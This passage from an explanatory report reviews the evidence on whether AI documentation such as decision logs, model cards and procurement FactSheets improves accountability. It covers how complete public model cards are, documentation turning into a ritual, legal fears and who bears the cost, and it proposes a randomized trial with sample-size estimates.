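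| SR 26-2 | Key modelling choices, assumptions and judgements | Validators, managers and bank supervisors | No fixed period | Guidance, not enforceable in itself |

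## Does keeping such records improve accountability?

Rules that require documentation assume that once somebody has written a choice down, somebody else will question it, correct it or choose better next time. Winecoff and Bogen looked for support for this idea in 37 proposals for documenting AI and 22 papers with evidence from practice. They identified four ways documentation could help. It could inform the people who use a model, help colleagues from different teams work together, prompt developers to think about ethics, and improve development and oversight more generally. But they describe the evidence directly linking documentation to better governance as limited.

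Most of the 37 proposals in Winecoff and Bogen's list of publications have had little or no testing. For 26 of them, the only check was that somebody had filled in the format for a real or hypothetical example, and another four had no evaluation. The empirical papers in the list comprise eleven laboratory studies, seven workplace studies and four studies of published documents, with one paper counted in two of these groups. Winecoff and Bogen chose papers for their relevance, partly on experts' advice, so they may have missed some. Most of the proposals are for documenting data, models or whole systems, so their results apply to decision logs only by analogy.

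### Four ways a record could help

The best-tested idea is that documentation informs its readers, and the results are mixed. In one study, people without technical training used a model's documentation to judge its risks, and a significant proportion could not correctly say what the model was for. Another reader expected to give up after 30 to 40 seconds of hard searching. Documents that let readers try out the model improved their understanding. Such studies test reasonably well whether people understand a document, but not whether they then make better decisions. For example, AutoServe's project manager could have fully understood that Max had deleted the leads near 500 and still have had no say in it.

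The evidence on collaboration mostly describes how people use documents at work. Many practitioners skim the documentation and then ask for a meeting, and designers often prefer to talk to the data scientists directly. A record can still make these conversations more productive by helping the reader ask better questions. This benefit shrinks when the author has left or works for another company. For example, a dealer who bought leads from AutoServe would have had little chance to question Max in person.

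Karen Boyd compared machine learning engineers who had a datasheet for their training data with engineers who did not. Those with the datasheet were more likely to raise ethical concerns without being asked. However, the others often recognised similar concerns once prompted, and both groups struggled to turn them into a concrete plan. A colleague who asks the right question may therefore achieve much of what a datasheet does.

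People with a plan may still lack the power to carry it out. Winecoff and Bogen describe an ethnographic study of a company whose staff knew that social identities are complicated, but the company labelled race as a set of mutually exclusive categories because business demands largely determined what it documented. A decision record could have preserved the staff's objection, but somebody with authority would still have had to act on it.

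The broadest claim, that documentation improves development in general, has the weakest support. It rests largely on practitioners' own accounts and on the reasoning of people who propose new formats. Sambasivan and colleagues studied data problems that caused harm later in AI projects. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) reports that they identified insufficient documentation as a trigger in 20 percent of 53 cases, or about 11. This is evidence that poor records can contribute to such problems. But it can't show how much improving records would reduce the risk, because it covers only projects that had problems, and trouble-free projects may have had equally poor documentation.

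Autischer (2025) gives another example from auditing, a trial certification of an AI system that no longer had an active development team. Complete documentation was important because nobody was left to fill the gaps. The assessment catalogue gave this thorough review a clear structure but was cumbersome and slow to use.

### What people in companies report

Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 practitioners, of whom 12 worked at AI platform companies, eight at large technology companies and four at consultancies. All of them already worked on documentation, so they probably favoured it more than most of their colleagues did. Even so, a lack of incentives was among their most common complaints. Some engineers said that documentation did not count towards promotion, and some consultants had clients who told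 them not to prioritise it.

One participant also described problems with staff turnover: a model had changed many times within a few months before its owner left, so others found it difficult to update the documentation. Nine of the 24 participants had used public templates such as model cards, and several found questions about future misuse particularly hard to answer.

Participants had more success where other work depended on the document. Some companies required it before a product launch, listed it among a project's deliverables or built meetings around it. Others had people keep rough notes and tidy them at the end of each stage. Chang and Custis recommend these methods and say they hope to test them later. The interviews show which practices experienced people favour, but nobody measured whether their models improved.

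Outside pressure also seems to affect how much people document. For *AI Documentation*, Königstorfer and Thalmann (2022) interviewed practitioners about regulated uses, where software must be certified or validated before deployment. The amount of documentation depended on how risky the use was. Ordinary software documentation did not give auditors enough evidence, and companies had no AI-specific guidelines. This fits what Chang and Custis heard about launch reviews, that people write more when they expect to be questioned. It doesn't show that the extra documentation led to better decisions.

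More recent interviews suggest that informal habits persist. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), some participants recorded fairness requirements in task-tracking tools such as Jira, but many reported no formal documentation and relied on internal meetings. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* adds that practitioners struggle to keep documentation up to date when models change quickly.

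### How fully developers complete model cards

Companies rarely publish their internal records, so researchers have counted what developers write in public. Most counts use Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Its model cards are a poor guide to the contents of a decision log, but they show which questions people tend to skip when documentation is voluntary.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed nearly 75,000 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 43 percent had a model card. Of these cards, 74.3 percent had a section on training but only 17.4 percent had one on limitations, so about 7 percent of all the models came with a section on limitations (0.428 × 0.174).

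Cards have become more common since then. In 2025, 67 percent of models on the site had one, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), and the median card was about 238 words long. It is harder to say whether the cards have become more informative, because researchers have used different samples and tests.

The largest recent count, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), used software to extract information about 97,940 models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rated 100 cards by how much detail they gave, and *Learning From the Best* (November 2026) includes a close reading of 18 popular cards.

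| Source | Sample | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | Keywords for each section | Limitations in 17.4 percent, evaluation in 15.4 percent |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 cards, 2025 | Level of detail | Evaluation metrics in over 90 percent, unsuitable uses in roughly 60 percent |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models, January 2026 | Safety-related content | Present for 75.2 percent |
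| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, 2026 | Fields that software could extract | Limitations for 16.7 percent, safety risks for 9.8 percent |
| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular cards, 2026 | Keywords for intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | Present in 12 of 18 |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models. In the 2022 data, 39 percent of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models covered limitations, more than twice the overall share. Within the top group, however, Chae and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's downloads and the depth of its documentation, and who developed the model mattered more.

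Findings also depend on how the records are analysed. Erfan and colleagues report that none of their 97,940 records stated an intended use. That can't be an accurate description of the cards. *Learning From the Best* notes, for instance, that the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion has sections on intended use, misuse and limitations. The software apparently failed to extract this kind of information, so the zero is weak evidence about what developers document.

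A completed section may still be of little use. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often gave general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing any test or observed failure. A disclaimer can protect the developer without helping the reader decide whether to use the model, and among the 100 most downloaded models in 2022, 89 percent of the limitations sections contained one.

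### Does the record become a ritual?

The accounting scholar Michael Power made the classic case for this worry in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often check an organisation's control systems rather than the work itself. Organisations therefore learn to produce what auditors can check, and the audit reassures people whether or not the work has improved. A data team in this position would complete every decision record on time without changing how it works.

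Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners documenting AI systems under time pressure sometimes copy text from another system's documentation, or leave questions blank rather than look for the answer. The practitioners covered by *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* fear that documentation could become a compliance exercise. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), on Canada's public register of AI systems, argues that careless documentation can strengthen the appearance of accountability without addressing the harm.

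Reviewers can encourage companies to treat documentation as a ritual. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US public bodies, asks companies that sell AI to governments to complete a "FactSheet" of 23 open questions. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coalition's internal reviews focus mainly on whether the answers are complete rather than accurate. A company that wants to pass such a review has little reason to do more than answer every question.

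The requirements that encourage box-filling also get busy people to write anything down, as the interviews by Chang and Custis suggest, so box-filling alone is not a reason to stop asking for records. A better response would be for a reviewer to pick a few entries at random, rerun the rejected options and ask the people named what they had disagreed about. If one entry in ten lacks substance, checking five at random gives a 41 percent chance of finding at least one such entry (1 − 0.9⁵), and checking 20 gives an 88 percent chance.

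Such checks would not remove the problem entirely, since people also adapt their work to what others record. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence that employees resist record-keeping imposed for accountability. They also found tensions between what organisations want from records and what outsiders require. A data scientist who knows that every formal trial will be logged might, for instance, try out ideas elsewhere first, which would defeat the purpose of counting trials.

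### Do people write reasons that look good?

The FactSheets provide the clearest evidence that keeping such records improves accountability, at least in public. Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies. The researchers rated the answers in the FactSheets from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information). Sixteen FactSheets got the top score for their answers on intended use, while 22 got the lowest score for their answers on training data.

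Performance was also poorly documented. Twenty-one FactSheets gave no results, and 18 of these mentioned a performance measure without giving a number. Some vendors answered the question about performance with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time. That figure may well interest buyers, but it doesn't measure how often the reports are wrong.

Vendors had a good reason to write this way, because the coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable register that works as a marketplace. Several vendors told the researchers that they saw the form as a chance to stand out. Kuehnert and colleagues were therefore studying documents close to advertising. An internal decision record has a different audience, and its author usually isn't trying to win customers.

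The person writing an entry may still be trying to impress a manager. Max could have written that he deleted the awkward leads "to improve data quality", which sounds better than saying that the other options made the model less accurate. People plausibly do this in internal logs, but none of the research described here compares data scientists' written reasons with the reasons they had at the time. The tests of AI agents' stated reasons don't establish whether people do it. A self-serving reason is easier to challenge if the entry also lists the rejected options and their results.

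### Does the fear of lawsuits empty the record?

A candid entry such as "We did not check the effect on self-employed applicants" can help the next data scientist, but a rejected applicant's lawyer could also use it against the organisation in court. People who expect their notes to be used as evidence may write less, or move frank discussion to phone calls.

The vendors interviewed by Kuehnert and colleagues said that legal risk and competition limited what they were willing to disclose, and earlier interview studies cited in the paper found similar concerns. The evidence that such concerns affect internal records is weaker. Winecoff and Bogen call it plausible that practitioners worry about outsiders obtaining notes on ethical harms, but they don't cite a measurement of it. It is not known how much the fear of lawsuits shortens decision logs.

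Companies also have to weigh this worry against the risk of having no record, since a company accused of inadequate testing, as Earnest was, has to show what it tested. An entry can help its defence if it shows that the team noticed a problem, considered the alternatives and chose one for a stated reason. Entries about problems the team noticed and ignored will not help the company, but a forum has good reason to want them.

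How a forum reacts to bad news probably affects what people tell it later. One public official told Kuehnert and colleagues about a vendor who willingly gave imperfect answers because it felt safe in the relationship and "knew it wasn't a 'gotcha'". This is a single account from the buyer's side, but it suggests that a client who wants honest entries should treat an "unknown" as a reason to run a test rather than a breach of contract, though a regulator can't always be so forgiving.

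### Who pays, and who benefits?

Of the four objections, the one about the effort of keeping records has the most consistent support. The person who makes a choice already knows the reason for it, so the record mainly helps other people. In Chang and Custis's study, a participant who led documentation at a large company said that practitioners get very little benefit from model cards. Winecoff and Bogen found the same split between the people who write documentation and those who use it, and they count it among the causes of poor documentation.

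Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research write 42 detailed model cards, which took 40 minutes each on average. At that rate, a company with 500 models would need about 333 hours, or roughly eight working weeks for one person. A more extensive format for describing datasets took two to three hours per dataset, not counting the time to gather the information. A decision record is shorter than a model card or a dataset description, but a project needs several.

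Documentation can save its writers time later. An engineer told Chang and Custis that being able to look up earlier work "saves us a lot of time", and others said that documentation made it easier to bring new colleagues into a project. But writers face immediate deadlines, and the later savings may go to a different team. These savings are also estimates by people who already favoured documentation.

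The imbalance is easier to correct than the other problems, because a manager can change who bears the burden of keeping records. A company can include the writing time in the project plan and count good records in performance reviews. A client can pay for the log as part of the contract. Automation also reduces the work, but somebody still needs time to write down the reasons.

### The missing comparison

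Testing whether decision logs work would require comparing projects that keep them with similar projects that don't, and counting the errors found, disputes resolved or harm avoided. None of the research described here makes this comparison, and Winecoff and Bogen call the evidence "limited" for documentation of every kind. They also note that most of the empirical work looks at a single point in time, so it shows little about how a practice develops over the years.

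The closest thing to a field experiment measured downloads rather than accountability. Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 popular models with little or no documentation, using 92 similar models as a control group. They added the cards in two batches and compared downloads over the three weeks before and after. Average weekly downloads rose by 29 percent in the second batch, with an uncertainty range of about 11 to 48 percent. In the first batch they rose by 2.2 percent, no more than in the control group, possibly because the period included Thanksgiving. Even a clear result would have shown only that documentation attracts users, and a good description of a model's limits should deter some of them.

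Laboratory tests of tools such as Callisto come closer to answering this question in one respect, because they measured whether people understood their predecessors' work. But the tests lasted a session rather than a whole project, and they did not involve real decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or benefit.

A convincing trial could take place in a large company or public agency that plans to introduce decision logs anyway. It would work roughly as follows:

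1. The organisation draws lots to decide which teams start keeping logs now and which continue with their usual documentation for another year. Choosing whole teams prevents colleagues from copying each other's habits. Volunteers would not do, because careful teams are more likely to volunteer.
2. Both groups get the same extra time for each project. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the additional hours rather than the log.
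3. Reviewers who took no part in the work examine every project with the same effort. They look for mistakes and try to establish who made each important choice, what the alternatives were and how much the result depends on it.
4. The researchers follow the projects after launch and record complaints, disputes, corrections and harm to the people affected, as well as the hours spent on the logs.

The third step addresses a measurement problem. If a log makes mistakes easier to see, teams that keep one will report more of them, even if they make fewer. The researchers could avoid this problem by planting known mistakes in copies of the projects and measuring what share the reviewers find with and without the log.

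They should also record what managers and clients do with the entries, because accountability in Bovens's sense depends on how the people receiving an account respond to it. If reviewers find more mistakes but no manager delays a launch or changes a model, the log has improved little beyond the documentation.

Such a trial would need many projects. Suppose that reviewers find a planted mistake in 50 percent of projects with ordinary documentation and 65 percent of those with a log. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs about

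7.85 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167 projects.

The required number of projects would be higher in practice, because projects by the same team resemble each other. It is also much higher for rare events. If serious harm occurs in 2 percent of projects and logs cut this to 1 percent, the same formula gives about 2,300 projects per group. A single trial could plausibly show whether logs help reviewers find mistakes, but few organisations build enough models to measure an effect on serious harm. That evidence would have to come from many organisations that record harm in the same way.
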